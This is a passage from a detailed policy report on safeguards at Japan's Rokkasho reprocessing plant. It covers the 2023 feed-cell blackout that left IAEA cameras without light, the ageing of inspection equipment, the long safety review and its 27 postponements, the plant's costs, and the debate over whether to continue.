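Most of the plutonium at Rokkasho is still inside spent fuel. The pools hold 2,968 tonnes of this fuel, according to Nation Thailand's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (2025). If it contains as much plutonium per tonne as the fuel in the active test, the pools hold about 25 tonnes of plutonium, seven times what JNFL separated.

| Material | Amount | What inspectors look for |
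|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | 2,968 tonnes (2025) | An assembly leaving the pools |
| MOX powder in store | 3,329 kg of plutonium (end of 2008) | A canister leaving the store |
| Plutonium in solution or equipment | 276 kg (end of 2008) | A change in a tank's level or a glove box's neutron count |
| High-level liquid waste | 229 cubic metres (March 2026) | Plutonium added or removed |
| Uranium powder | Product of the active test | A broken seal or a missing bottle |

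The IAEA's detection deadlines of one month for separated plutonium and three months for spent fuel still apply when the plant is idle, so locking the building and inspecting it once a year would not be enough. Inspectors can use seals to reduce their work. In the uranium store, for example, four cameras cover the route to the storage bays, and when a bay is full or no longer in use, inspectors block the rail of its transfer machine and seal the block, as Ehinger and Johnson describe.

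Radioactive decay also changes the stored powder. By 2026, nearly three fifths of the plutonium-241 present in 2008 had decayed into americium. If plutonium-241 made up 10% of the plutonium at the start, about 6% of the original plutonium would now be americium, or more than 200 kg of a 3.6-tonne stock. Yet the stock listed in the table that CNIC published in 2025 is only 2 kg below the published figure for the end of 2008, which suggests that the public figures do not fully allow for decay. This loss does not mean that material is missing, since it can be calculated from the original isotopic composition. But inspectors who measured a canister again today would have to correct its old record for decay before comparing the two.

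### How inspectors check that nothing moves

Inspectors use cameras and radiation detectors to monitor the ways out of the pools and the powder store. A steady tank level shows that nobody has transferred solution, and the neutron detectors on the glove boxes should keep giving nearly the same count. JNFL also tells inspectors in advance about work that might affect their equipment, so they can compare its notice with what they see.

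The IAEA still had inspectors stationed at the plant in early 2023, and JNFL met them and the national inspectors every day. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation that the NRA has designated to carry out safeguards inspections, does some of the national work. Its account of the blackout, 核物質管理センター's *日本原燃株式会社再処理工場前処理建屋燃料供給セルA系におけるセル内照明の全消灯の発見及び原子力規制委員会への報告に関する遅れについて* (2023), describes one inspection day. Two inspectors arrived at about 8:50 on Monday 30 January. One reviewed camera records from Friday to Sunday between 9:00 and 15:00. The other supervised the inspection and then spent two hours in the controlled area while staff maintained safeguards instruments.

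The idle plant also needs many of its ordinary services. JNFL lists four kinds of its own equipment that safeguards depend on: power supplies for inspection instruments, lighting in the monitored areas, the sampling system with its air-driven tubes, and the sensors that feed the solution-monitoring software. High-level waste also needs constant cooling, and CNIC's *Accident list* (2023) includes a July 2022 entry about the cooling of a waste feed tank at Rokkasho.

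Instrument failures can be hard to notice when a plant is idle. A frozen camera image of an empty cell looks much like a live one, and a dead sensor on an unused tank may give the same flat line as a working one. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the instruments are working. The IAEA's systems send "state-of-health" data for this purpose, but these data might not reveal a problem outside the instrument, such as a burnt-out lamp.

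### The 2014 blackouts and the backup lamps

Spent fuel travels from the storage building through a water channel to two feed cells, A and B, where cranes pass it to the shears. Two IAEA surveillance cameras in each cell monitor fuel movements.

JNFL had installed 11 lamps in each cell so that workers could see to maintain the crane with remote-controlled arms. The cameras used the same light. All the lamps were on a circuit that depended on the outside grid and had no backup generator. This was still true at the time of the March 2011 earthquake, so any loss of outside power then would have left the cameras without light.

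On 22 August 2014 lightning apparently caused a brief voltage drop, and all the lamps in the feed cells went out. Nobody noticed for about 24 hours. The lamps went out again in September when JNFL cut the power for electrical maintenance. The department in charge of the building had sent a notice, but JNFL's nuclear material management section, which was responsible for dealing with inspectors, overlooked it and did not warn them. According to the NMCC, inspectors had to verify spent fuel again after the 2014 power failure.

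JNFL responded by having operators check once a shift that the cells were not completely dark. It also drew a map of the lamps and improved its system for warning inspectors. In April 2015 the IAEA replied that these steps reduced the risk but did not fully deal with it, and asked for monitoring that would continue when outside power failed.

That September, with IAEA and NMCC inspectors present, JNFL tested the light in the cells and found that one lamp on the east wall was enough for the cameras. In March 2016 the parties agreed to connect three of the 11 lamps in each cell to a circuit with a diesel generator, so that the cameras would have light during a power cut. JNFL finished the work in January 2018, more than three years after the lightning.

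### How the backup failed

The bulbs began to fail before JNFL had finished the wiring. In October 2017 the manufacturer told JNFL that it had stopped making them, and JNFL could not buy enough of the remaining stock. The first of the three east-wall lamps in cell A failed that month, the second in October 2018 and the third in October 2021. JNFL replaced none of them until February 2023. The backup circuit in cell A therefore had fewer than three working lamps throughout its first five years, and none for the last 15 months of that period.

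The mechanical maintenance section knew about each failure. It judged the lamps by whether they gave workers enough light to maintain the crane, and the remaining lamps did. It planned to change the bulbs when the crane next needed maintenance, but no major job that needed the light came up between 2019 and 2023. JNFL had only 13 spare bulbs for the 106 lamps in its cells, 16 of which it needed for safeguards. The section chose to save the spares, although three of them would have restored the backup in cell A.

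The plant's repeated delays also contributed. In November 2018 JNFL decided to develop new light fittings before the plant was complete and install them afterwards, so each postponement of completion would also have delayed the installation. In June 2022 JNFL changed the plan so that replacement could begin in fiscal year 2023. In July it obtained 190 bulbs of another type, but these needed different sockets.

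Staff also understood less well than before why the lamps mattered. In January 2019 JNFL moved the remote-maintenance staff, along with responsibility for the lamps, from one section to another. JNFL's interviews with staff showed that the new section did not know that the lamps were on two circuits, or why. JNFL introduced a company-wide system for reporting faults in 2020, but the section did not enter the third failure because it still saw bulbs as something to handle itself.

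### Two hours without pictures

JNFL planned to inspect the lighting panels on Saturday 28 January 2023. Ten days earlier it had warned the IAEA, the NRA and the NMCC that some of the feed-cell lights would go out. Several sections considered the risk. They checked the power supply but not the bulbs, and all concluded that the cameras would have light because the backup circuit would stay on.

At about 10:00 an electrical crew switched off the panels and cell A went completely dark. The nearby rooms and corridors were closed because their lights were off too, so nobody looked into the cell. The crew restored power at about 12:00, so an operator who looked through the cell window on the regular round at about 13:30 saw nothing wrong.

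Cell B also nearly went dark. According to the NRA's first account of the blackout at JNFL's plant, only one of the three backup lamps there was working. Across the two cells, five of the six backup lamps had failed. In cell A, six of the cell's 11 lamps had already failed before the work began.

The inspectors had a chance to catch the problem two days later. An NMCC inspector noticed that most of the cells had been dark for about two hours, wrote down the times and camera numbers, and told the lead inspector. JNFL had given notice that backup lights would stay on in cells A and B. Each cell had two cameras, so four pictures should have been lit. The lead inspector saw only two, both from cell B, and assumed that one came from each cell.

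The screen identified cameras only by serial number, and the review manual did not show which number belonged to which cell. The lead inspector was busy and relied on memory instead of fetching the camera plan. Because the manual gave no criteria for judging whether the pictures matched the notice, the first inspector accepted the lead inspector's conclusion. The first inspector recorded the blackout in the review log, but the day's inspection was reported to superiors as having no problems.

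Shortly after 2:00 on 9 February, 12 days after the blackout, the IAEA emailed to ask why cell A had been completely dark. This was well within the three-month goal for spent fuel. JNFL found the burnt-out bulbs that morning and sent the IAEA an explanation the same evening.

The gap might have gone unnoticed if the IAEA had relied on the national inspectors' review of the pictures and not done its own. But the case also shows that several layers of checking are less useful when they share an assumption. JNFL's planners, the operator on the round and the lead inspector all believed that the backup lamps were on, so the later checks did little to correct the earlier ones.

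### Restoring continuity of knowledge

JNFL said that no fuel was in cell A during the blackout, and the crane's operating log showed that the crane had moved none. This is reasonable evidence that nothing happened, but it has a weakness for safeguards because the log belongs to the operator, which also controlled the lights and knew when they would go off.

The IAEA told JNFL and the Japanese authorities that the gap might affect its continuous surveillance of the spent fuel in the pools, and that inspectors might have to verify the fuel again. It repeated the warning later that day, after JNFL had found the cause. The pools are in another building and hold nearly 3,000 tonnes of fuel. Two hours of darkness in an empty room could still matter because fuel can leave the pools through the feed cells. If nobody can show that none left that way, the earlier count of assemblies may no longer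 be enough to account for the fuel.

Checking the fuel again would be a large job. In the active test, a PWR assembly held nearly half a tonne of fuel and a BWR assembly about 0.17 tonnes. At those weights, 2,968 tonnes would be at least 6,500 assemblies if all were PWR, and about 17,000 if all were BWR. Inspectors could measure a random sample, but even counting all the assemblies would take time.

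The neutron and radiation detectors in the cell walls, which do not need light, and the overhead cameras in the storage building may have provided better evidence than the crane log. Anyone taking fuel from the pools would have had to lift it in front of those cameras, and JNFL's lighting work was in the building next door. If the detector and camera records were complete, it is very unlikely that someone removed an assembly unseen. Neither JNFL nor the NMCC mentions whether the IAEA used these records to fill the gap. The NMCC's report, dated 24 March 2023, also does not make clear whether inspectors verified the fuel again, as they had after 2014.

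### What the NRA required

On 22 February 2023 NRA staff proposed ordering JNFL to find the cause, prevent a repeat and report within a month. JNFL's first report blamed poor maintenance rules and sections that did not share information. In April NRA staff recommended sending the report back. The NRA objected that JNFL had written that all its sections knew the cells must not go dark, but had not made clear who was responsible for the bulbs. JNFL later answered this criticism in a set of slides.

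In its second report, in February 2024, JNFL was more critical of itself. It concluded that its nuclear material management section had never turned the inspectors' needs into rules for other sections, and that senior managers had paid too little attention to safeguards. The NRA's staff accepted the explanation and remedies in March 2024. In their evaluation, they said they would confirm the safeguards measures through on-site inspections and raise the matter with JNFL's president.

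JNFL had replaced the three bulbs by 23 February 2023, and on 6 March it confirmed that every lamp needed for safeguards was working. Operators now check each bulb daily. Between 21 February and 14 December they reported 23 failures in the monitored areas, or about one every 13 days. That is a high rate for a fault that JNFL had previously left each section to handle, and it makes the earlier blackout seem much less like chance.

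JNFL also planned to finish replacing the old fittings in fiscal year 2024 and to switch to long-lasting LED lamps by the end of fiscal year 2027. It planned to change the power supply for lights in monitored areas other than the feed cells by the end of fiscal year 2024, so that cameras there could also keep working without outside power. Lightning had exposed the same weakness in the feed cells a decade earlier.

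As part of the remedy, JNFL now requires at least one of cell A's three backup lamps to work, which looks too lenient. The 2015 test showed that one lamp gives the cameras enough light, but a cell that only just meets this standard would go dark if one more bulb failed. Cell B was in that condition in January 2023. Daily checks reduce the risk, but a minimum of two working lamps would be safer.

JNFL's earlier remedies had also been narrow. In August 2020, workers dismantling scaffolding in the powder building apparently knocked a metal pipe against a junction box and damaged the IAEA and NRA seals on it. JNFL staff found the damage while fitting covers to protect the seals. The company then added work near seals and inspection instruments to its risk checks, but left out lighting and power. It had changed its warning procedure after one accident and its checks on work near seals and instruments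 after another, without considering what else the inspectors relied on.

JNFL began trying the new system in March 2023 in the building that houses the feed cells, and extended it to the whole plant in late June. By mid-December staff had assessed 701 planned jobs and found 37 that could affect safeguards. They put up temporary lights for 17, covered inspection instruments for 12 and arranged bypass power for four. JNFL estimated that the added reviews and checks would take 568 working days a year, and assigned three more people to the section. It also visits 150 seals, instruments and other inspection points every quarter.

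### How the other equipment ages

Replacing a detector is harder than replacing a light bulb because inspectors have to show that the new detector's readings mean the same as the old one's. JNFL's reports on the blackout cover only equipment that JNFL owns, and Ehinger and Johnson described the IAEA's instruments as of 2009. Neither source shows which cameras, detectors or computers the IAEA has replaced since 2009. But the design of the instruments indicates which tests are possible while the plant is idle. The table combines checks that Ehinger and Johnson list with other tests that would suit this equipment.

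| Equipment | Likely problem with age | Test possible in an idle plant | What that test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron detectors | Faulty amplifiers or power supplies | A sealed source or an old powder canister | Response to moving powder |
| Gamma-ray detectors | Worn electric coolers | An old canister with a known isotopic mixture | Response to new mixtures |
| Cameras | Fading sensors, failed lamps | A picture taken with only the backup lights on | The view of fuel in motion |
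| Tank gauges | Drift, blocked air tubes | A portable pressure gauge | Behaviour during transfers |
| Computers and software | No spare parts or security updates | Replay of data from the active test | Operations that the test never included |
| Data cables | Damage or tampering | A cable tester or reflected light pulses | Faults elsewhere in the system |
| Seals | Corrosion or accidental damage | Inspection on site | What happened while a seal was broken |

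Neutron detector tubes usually outlast their electronics. Detectors on the glove boxes send their signals through 30 connection units and a fibre-optic loop to a computer. A second system monitors the temporary canister store, with 18 detectors on each of the two production lines. If one amplifier's sensitivity changes, the computer may show plutonium moving from one glove box to the next although nothing has moved. This error is easier to recognise in an idle plant, because the true distribution of plutonium should be almost constant.

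Inspectors need radioactive sources of known strength to test new detectors, but these sources also weaken with age. Californium-252, commonly used to test neutron detectors, has a half-life of only about 2.6 years, so a source made in 2006 would emit neutrons at about 0.5% of its original rate by 2026. Inspectors would need new sources and a way to link them to those used in the first calibration.

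The powder canisters can serve as another standard. Most of the paired neutrons that the canister counter detects come from plutonium-240, which has a half-life of more than 6,500 years. A canister should therefore give almost the same reading now as it did in 2007, after a small correction for the isotopes that decay faster. If new electronics give the expected readings for several old canisters, that is good evidence that the electronics work. But the comparison is valid only if the store's surveillance record is complete, because otherwise a wrong reading could mean a faulty detector or a changed canister.

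For most of the monitored tanks, inspectors rely on JNFL's own sensors, so when JNFL replaces one, it also changes the inspectors' source of data. A portable gauge can show whether the new sensor reads the pressure correctly, and a transfer to a neighbouring tank tests both tanks at once. Neither method gives the volume unless the tank's original calibration is still valid, and JNFL has to determine whether it is as part of its wider work on old equipment.

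The plant has produced little new data on normal operations since 2008, so the monitoring software may have to compare the restarted plant with patterns from the active tests. Inspectors could run the old data through a replacement system to see whether it raises the same alarms. Matching alarms would show that the two systems treat that data alike, but both could still miss a diversion.

The IAEA's multinational staff changes continually, which Ehinger and Johnson listed among the difficulties of building the system. By the end of 2026, more than 18 years had passed since the plant last cut fuel, and few of the inspectors who watched it run are likely to be on duty when it starts again. Their successors can study the records but have had no chance to see a normal day of cutting and separation. The NMCC has added pictures of the normal camera screen and labelled cell plans to its manual,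 and it trains every inspector once a year on the 2023 lighting case.

Funding affects how quickly this work can happen. Governments besides Japan's supported much of the development of the original system. Johnson and Ehinger thought the IAEA could not afford the full cost of safeguards at such a plant. They also warned that high-maintenance instruments can defeat their purpose, because inspectors then have to visit the site for repairs instead of measurements.

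### Design changes and preparation for restart

An idle plant can still change. JNFL's estimates of its new workload assume about 430 risk assessments a month, a rough indication of how much work goes on at the site. Much of this work is routine maintenance, but safety construction can add pipes, pumps and walls, and inspectors must make sure that none of them provides an undeclared route for plutonium.

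Since December 2023, JNFL's rules have required any section planning to add, alter or remove equipment covered by the design information to tell the nuclear material management section during planning. That section then sends updated information to the NRA if necessary and informs the IAEA of changes that may affect safeguards. Inspectors can compare the new drawings with what they find in accessible rooms, but in contaminated cells they have to rely more on remote cameras, earlier records and the behaviour of liquid in the tanks.

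The new rules help only if staff recognise that a change matters. Before 2023, JNFL's sections already knew they should report lights going out, yet nobody reported the dead bulbs. The morning meeting, where managers review the day's risky jobs, now also covers work that affects safeguards. In October 2023, a comment there led staff to stop one job and reconsider their precautions.

JNFL's confirmation run will give inspectors their best chance to test the monitors before new fuel enters the process. If JNFL moves the remaining plutonium solution between tanks and turns it into powder, inspectors can check the pressure gauges, take samples through the air-driven tubes and watch the glove-box detectors respond to fresh material. The curium counters would also measure new canisters of real waste glass for the first time since 2013. However, the 276 kg of plutonium outside the powder store equals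 only about two weeks' production at full capacity.

The run cannot test the feed-cell monitors in the same way, because JNFL will not cut any new fuel. Inspectors could check the cameras and the crane's path with a dummy assembly, and the detectors with a sealed source. The first full test of the cameras, lamps and detectors together will come when the crane lifts a spent fuel assembly into one of the feed cells.

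## Safety review and repeated postponement, 2011 to 2026

The inspectors have waited so long for two main reasons. Until 2013 JNFL could not make waste glass reliably. Since then it has been trying to show that the plant meets the safety standards Japan wrote after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. JNFL applied for a revised licence in January 2014, hoping to complete the plant that October. In September 2026 the NRA was still reviewing the detailed design.

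### What the NRA has to approve

The standards of December 2013 require JNFL to show that the plant would withstand stronger earthquakes than its designers had assumed, as well as tsunamis, tornadoes, volcanic ash, lightning, aircraft crashes, fires and flooding. JNFL also has to prepare for accidents in which the normal protection fails. The plant's liquid waste could boil if cooling failed, and hydrogen from the waste could explode.

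| Step | What JNFL must do | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence change | Show that the basic design meets the standards | Granted in July 2020 |
| Design and construction approval | Show the same for individual buildings, machines and pipes | Under review since 2021 |
| Safety rules | Write binding rules for running the plant | Application still to come |
| Construction | Build new protection and connect it to the old plant | Under way |
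| Accident drills | Practise the response to a severe accident | Still to come |
| Pre-use inspection | Prove that the equipment meets the rules | Begun where possible |

The licence change took six and a half years. Near the end, on 26 May 2020, the NRA consulted Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, which advises on whether a nuclear facility will serve only peaceful purposes. According to its minutes, the Commission met for 48 minutes, with the public excluded because of the pandemic. This was one of the few points at which the safety review touched on peaceful use, the question that concerns IAEA inspectors.

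The licence established what kinds of protection the plant needed, but not whether a particular pipe would survive a particular earthquake, a question JNFL has spent more than five years working on.

### Why the review is so slow

Utilities applying to restart reactors could study applications the NRA had already approved. JNFL had no such model, because Rokkasho is Japan's only commercial-scale reprocessing plant. It is also a set of large chemical works in many buildings linked by tunnels, and its equipment is far more varied than a reactor's.

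JNFL's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年6月8日時点）* (2026) lists 2,508 items of equipment, 14,215 sections of pipe and 199 valves in the earthquake review alone. To keep this manageable, JNFL first explained its design results for a few representative cases, which its figures imply were 30 items of equipment, 11 pipe sections and two valves. It presented the results for all the others at a single meeting on 8 June 2026. The NRA can hardly have examined more than 14,000 pipe sections that day, so much of the detailed checking has to rely on the documents JNFL submits afterwards.

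JNFL also had trouble with its "ground model", a description of the soil and rock under and around the buildings. Engineers use it to calculate how an earthquake deep below would shake the foundations. Soft ground amplifies shaking at some frequencies more than others. For a single layer of soil on hard rock, the strongest amplification occurs at about:

**frequency = wave speed ÷ (4 × thickness of the layer)**

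In a hypothetical example, earthquake waves travel at 400 metres a second through a layer of ground 20 metres thick, giving the layer a natural frequency of 5 cycles a second. If the true speed is 300 metres a second, the frequency is 3.75. A tank that naturally sways about four times a second would shake much harder than the engineers had calculated. The buildings' movement determines the forces on the equipment inside, so a change to the ground model can mean recalculating the forces on thousands of items.

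IPFM's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* cites the ground model as a major reason for the slow progress that led to the August 2024 postponement. It also reports that the NRA worried about a "schedule-driven" project, in which a deadline determines how much checking gets done.

Some of the delay is JNFL's own fault. Tatsujiro Suzuki, a former vice-chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argues in a 2023 IPFM post that the company lacks the expertise to manage such a complex project. Most of its senior executives come from the utilities and other shareholders, and its technology comes from several suppliers. He quotes the NRA telling JNFL that the company did not understand its own permit well enough to confirm the design and had not visited the site to check.

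Suzuki is a critic of reprocessing, but JNFL's president, Naohiro Masuda, has conceded part of the point. Jiji Press quotes him as saying that "there was a gap" between what the company thought it had to explain and what the NRA wanted to know. JNFL responded with a list of some 700 items to explain, which both sides could use to follow progress, but only after the detailed design had been under review for several years. The plant's size meant that the review was bound to take long, but it does not explain JNFL's delay in establishing what the NRA was asking for.

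### The completion dates

| Announced | Target for completion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1997 | Original plan |
| Before and during the trials | July 2005, then July 2006, then August 2007 | A series of problems, some with equipment |
| January 2009 | August 2009 | Damaged melter and waste leak |
| August 2009 | October 2010 | Recovery from the leak and melter repairs |
| September 2010 | October 2012 | More melter tests and improvements |
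| September 2012 | October 2013 | Melter tests held up after the 2011 earthquake |
| January 2014 | October 2014 | New safety standards |
| October 2014 | March 2016 | Safety review |
| November 2015 | First half of fiscal year 2018 | Safety review and extra construction |
| December 2017 | First half of fiscal year 2021 | Safety review and extra construction |
| August 2020 | First half of fiscal year 2022 | Safety work required under the new licence |
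| December 2022 | Early in fiscal year 2024 | Review of the detailed design |
| August 2024 | Fiscal year 2026 (by March 2027) | Review of the detailed design, including the ground model |

The table leaves out many shorter delays, most of them during the active test. The last two rows are the 26th and 27th postponements. Masuda blamed the length of the review when announcing the 27th, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024).

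From January 2009 onwards, JNFL typically set each new target about a year and a half ahead, though the interval ranged from seven months to almost four years. Between January 2009 and August 2024, a period of 15 years and 7 months, the target slipped by 17 years and 7 months. JNFL solved problems in those years, including the melter failures and the licence change, but each time it underestimated the work that remained.

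### The schedule from 2024 to December 2026

In August 2024, JNFL planned to finish explaining its design by November 2025 and win approval by March 2026. The plan seemed on course at first. In May 2025, JNFL's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2025年５月20日時点）* (2025) reported no delay that would affect the overall plan for its explanations. A company official told The Japan Times that JNFL was "now confident to a certain degree" of completing the plant in fiscal 2026.

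JNFL then missed both milestones. In January 2026, with the explanations already two months late, it still published an operating plan with the same start date as its December 2024 plan, as IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* notes. By the end of April, 26 of the roughly 700 items remained, but that count understated the remaining work because JNFL had yet to present most of its detailed results.

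JNFL finished its explanations on 8 June, more than six months late. Before it could get approval, it still had to prepare a revised application containing everything that had changed during the review, which it expected to take another three to four months. Saitama Shimbun reported that it was still unclear when the review would end.

The official target nevertheless stayed the same. Four days later Kansai Electric, which has to tell Fukui Prefecture when its spent fuel will leave, explained how JNFL hoped to meet the target. JNFL would inspect the melters and separate the old sea-discharge pipe without waiting for the accident drills to finish. On 18 June the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called completion a task that Japan must achieve without fail, according to the ministry's record of a meeting with the utilities. Doing several jobs at once can recover some time, but it leaves less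 room for problems and cannot bring forward an approval JNFL has not yet applied for.

Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, had already called a delay certain. He responded to the energy agency's warning in July by asking for a new schedule that JNFL could realistically meet. The utilities began sending JNFL extra staff on 27 July, about 30 in the first days.

JNFL's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年7月28日時点）* (2026) reports that, as of 28 July, the company had submitted 109 of 136 supporting documents for ten groups of hazards, including earthquakes, tornadoes and volcanic eruptions. Of the 27 still missing, 12 concerned earthquakes. JNFL's timetable for submitting and discussing such documents extended to the week of 21 December, although it called everything after August provisional. It also expected to keep revising documents after it filed the application. At a meeting with the government and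 the utilities on 6 August, JNFL said it would promptly inform Aomori Prefecture and the village if it had to change the completion schedule.

On 7 September the NRA told JNFL to keep preparing the revised application, according to the NRA's *第592回核燃料施設等の新規制基準適合性に係る審査会合 日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026). It also told the company to work out how the confirmation run would fit with the safety rules and inspections if held before completion. By then, JNFL had not announced a 28th postponement.

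In early December 2026, less than four months remained before the March 2027 deadline for completion. Even if JNFL filed the application in the autumn, it would still have to get the design and safety rules approved, connect the new equipment, hold the drills, finish the inspections and obtain the NRA's confirmation. It is therefore very unlikely to meet the deadline.

JNFL could also shorten the schedule by postponing some work until after completion. In December 2025 it proposed to confirm the melters' performance only after completion, which a member of Aomori's assembly rejected. Opponents of the plant have asked whether "start of operation" has a settled meaning, because Kansai Electric told Fukui's assembly in August 2026 that JNFL was still discussing the definitions with the NRA and others. An announcement of completion could therefore mean less than it would have a few years ago.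 For IAEA inspectors, the dates on which JNFL moves leftover solution and cuts new fuel matter more than the official completion date.

### What the plant costs

JNFL estimated in 1989 that the plant would cost 760 billion yen to build. By June 2025, the Nuclear Reprocessing and Decommissioning Facilitation Organization (NuRO), which collects money from the utilities to pay for reprocessing, put the construction cost at 3.7 trillion yen (about 25 billion dollars), nearly five times as much. NuRO put the total cost, including 40 years of operation and eventual dismantling, at 15.6 trillion yen, up from an estimate of 13.9 trillion in 2017.

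If the plant reprocessed its full 800 tonnes every year for 40 years, the total cost would average about 490 million yen, or 3.3 million dollars, per tonne of fuel. At half that output, the cost per tonne would almost double, because most of the total is fixed.

According to IPFM, NuRO attributed the latest increase to new safety measures, current prices and the later completion date. Suzuki points out that the utilities' customers bear the cost of postponement, because the utilities pay an annual fee for the spent fuel they produce whether or not the plant runs. He complains that no independent body has analysed the estimates and that some of JNFL's shareholders are also its contractors.

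This arrangement probably weakens the pressure to finish the plant on time or abandon it, but the utilities are not indifferent, because they need somewhere to put their spent fuel.

### The case for persisting

The strongest practical reason to continue is the shortage of storage for spent fuel. Rokkasho's own 3,000-tonne pools are almost full. Nation Thailand reports that about 890 tonnes of the fuel there belong to Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) and 180 tonnes to Japan Atomic Power, and that no individual company's share had been disclosed before. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that three nuclear power stations will fill their pools within five years, including TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest. Its general manager warned that without solid plans for the fuel, "our power generation will stall sooner or later".

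Government policy also depends on the plant. The government wants to replace up to five reactors by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a repost of a Japan Times article. Utilities must state how they will dispose of spent fuel before they can license a reactor. Japanese law does not allow them to bury it directly, and they have said they will reprocess it.

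The plant also came with promises to Aomori. 浅石 (2026), slides by the head of a group suing over the plant, traces the site's selection to a bargain between utilities that needed somewhere for their waste and spent fuel and a prefecture that wanted development after an industrial scheme had failed. Aomori accepted the plant in April 1985, less than nine months after the utilities asked. Under a later agreement, if reprocessing runs into "severe difficulties", JNFL and its hosts will consider measures that include sending the stored fuel back to the power stations. Communities around those stations were not party to the agreement and could refuse to take the fuel.

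Aomori has already used this kind of leverage. An interim store for spent fuel opened at Mutsu, in the same prefecture, in November 2024, according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. Particle.news' *Aomori Blocks 2026 Spent-Fuel Shipment to Mutsu Interim Storage*, a summary of press reports, says that Governor Miyashita refused to let TEPCO send about 60 tonnes there in fiscal 2026 because Rokkasho had no clear timetable. Miyashita does not want an interim store to become permanent. The delay at Rokkasho can therefore block interim storage that might otherwise give the utilities some relief.

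### The case against

Opponents answer that Japan could get the storage space more cheaply. Suzuki recommends dry casks, heavy containers cooled by air, which utilities can place at their power stations. He would also change the law so that Japan could bury spent fuel without reprocessing it, and let the government use the reprocessing fund to close the plant and pay JNFL's debts.

Reprocessing would free storage space slowly. JNFL expects to process 730 tonnes from fiscal 2027 to 2030, which would free about a quarter of the space in Rokkasho's pools by March 2031, about when the three power stations run out of room. Any delay would reduce that amount. Kansai Electric, which is already preparing dry storage in Fukui, told the prefecture in August that late completion would not greatly affect its plan for removing fuel, Saitama Shimbun reported. The utility said that JNFL might shorten the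 interval between completion and operation, and that it could itself send an extra 100 tonnes of fuel abroad for a reprocessing study. If that is right, Kansai Electric needs an early start at Rokkasho less than the government's urgency suggests.

The other main objection concerns plutonium. In 2018 the Atomic Energy Commission decided that Japan should reduce its stock of separated plutonium, or at least not let it grow. Most of it is in Britain and France, left over from earlier reprocessing contracts. A forecast presented to the Commission in March 2026 combined JNFL's operating plan with the utilities' plans for using plutonium fuel.

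| Fiscal year | Recovered at Rokkasho (tonnes) | Used in reactors (tonnes) | Stock at year end (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 45.0 |

The stock would rise by 1.4 tonnes in the first full year of operation, or about 175 significant quantities. A single year does not prove that the 2018 policy has failed, since reactors load new fuel at irregular intervals. The longer-term figures are harder to reconcile with the policy, because only four reactors have all the permits they need to burn plutonium fuel, and together they would normally use about 2.1 tonnes of plutonium a year. JNFL plans to recover more than that in fiscal 2030, and about three times as much at full capacity. To keep the stock from growing, Japan would need roughly three times as many such reactors or would have to run the plant at about a third of its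 capacity, which would make each tonne much more expensive. The government has the power to limit the rate of reprocessing, but Suzuki doubts that it will do so, because the policy is not legally binding.

The critics have the stronger argument on cost and plutonium. The storage shortage is real, but it is a reason to find more storage, which reprocessing provides only slowly. The commitments to Aomori are harder to dismiss, because a government that cancelled the plant would have to negotiate over nearly 3,000 tonnes of fuel that no other community has agreed to take. Suzuki adds that officials change posts every two or three years and have little reason to start such a dispute. This helps explain why the project continues after each postponement.

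Even if the plant were cancelled, inspectors would still have to safeguard the fuel, separated plutonium and liquid waste until they were moved or treated. They would also have to monitor the plant's dismantling.

### Planning around a date that keeps moving

Repeated short postponements can do more harm than one long delay, because people plan differently for a wait of 18 months than for one of 18 years. Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitoring system costs 50 million yen to replace and 10 million yen a year to keep patched. If the plant is due to start in two years, it makes sense to patch the system for 20 million yen and replace it just before the start, so that operators have newer equipment when they need it. But if the date keeps moving and the owner makes the same choice every time, after 18 years the owner will have spent 180 million yen on patches and will still have the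 old system.

JNFL decided to wait until the plant was complete before installing new lights in its shielded cells. Completion was postponed repeatedly, but no single postponement was long enough to make that decision look foolish.

Staffing is harder to postpone than equipment, because new inspectors have to learn the plant before fuel cutting resumes. Some will move on before the start if they arrive too early, and if they arrive late they will still be learning during the first months of operation. JNFL's uneven production plan complicates staffing further. The company expects to process the first 70 tonnes in the second half of fiscal 2027, 60 tonnes in the next half-year, 110 in the one after that, and none between April and September 2029.

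The repeated postponements also make budgeting difficult. The IAEA plans its programme in two-year periods, and the current window for the plant's start, October 2027 to March 2028, spans two of them. A six-month delay could leave money for extra inspectors in the wrong period, while the cost of maintaining old equipment continues in both. The Agency also has to justify spending on a plant that produces nothing when operating facilities need money from the same budget.

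The IAEA could reduce these problems by tying its preparations to events. For example, it could begin recruiting when the NRA approves the detailed design and bring in the full team when JNFL schedules its confirmation run. Both events have to happen before the plant cuts new fuel, and neither depends on JNFL's forecast being right. This works less well for equipment that takes years to design and test, because the IAEA would have to order it before it could be sure when the plant would start.

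The plant's start date should have little effect on when equipment already in use is replaced. Cameras at the storage pools and detectors around the powder store monitor material that is there now, so the IAEA and JNFL can replace them according to age and condition.

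## Proving that old plant equipment still works, 2020 to 2026

Before the NRA can confirm that the plant is complete, JNFL has to inspect about 6,000 items of equipment. Workers installed many of them roughly two decades ago, in cells that people can no longer enter. Since 2020 JNFL has been working out what evidence it can offer in place of the original tests. In 2026, after discussions with the NRA, it agreed to inspect more equipment directly and rely less on old records. But the required test of the waste-glass melters became easier.

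JNFL said in December 2020 that the pre-use inspection has to confirm that it built the plant in line with its licence and the NRA's technical standards. An inspector can look at a new pump, measure it and switch it on. For an old tank, JNFL has to show both that it was built correctly and that it has not deteriorated since. A test record from construction helps to show only the first.

### Why JNFL cannot repeat the original tests

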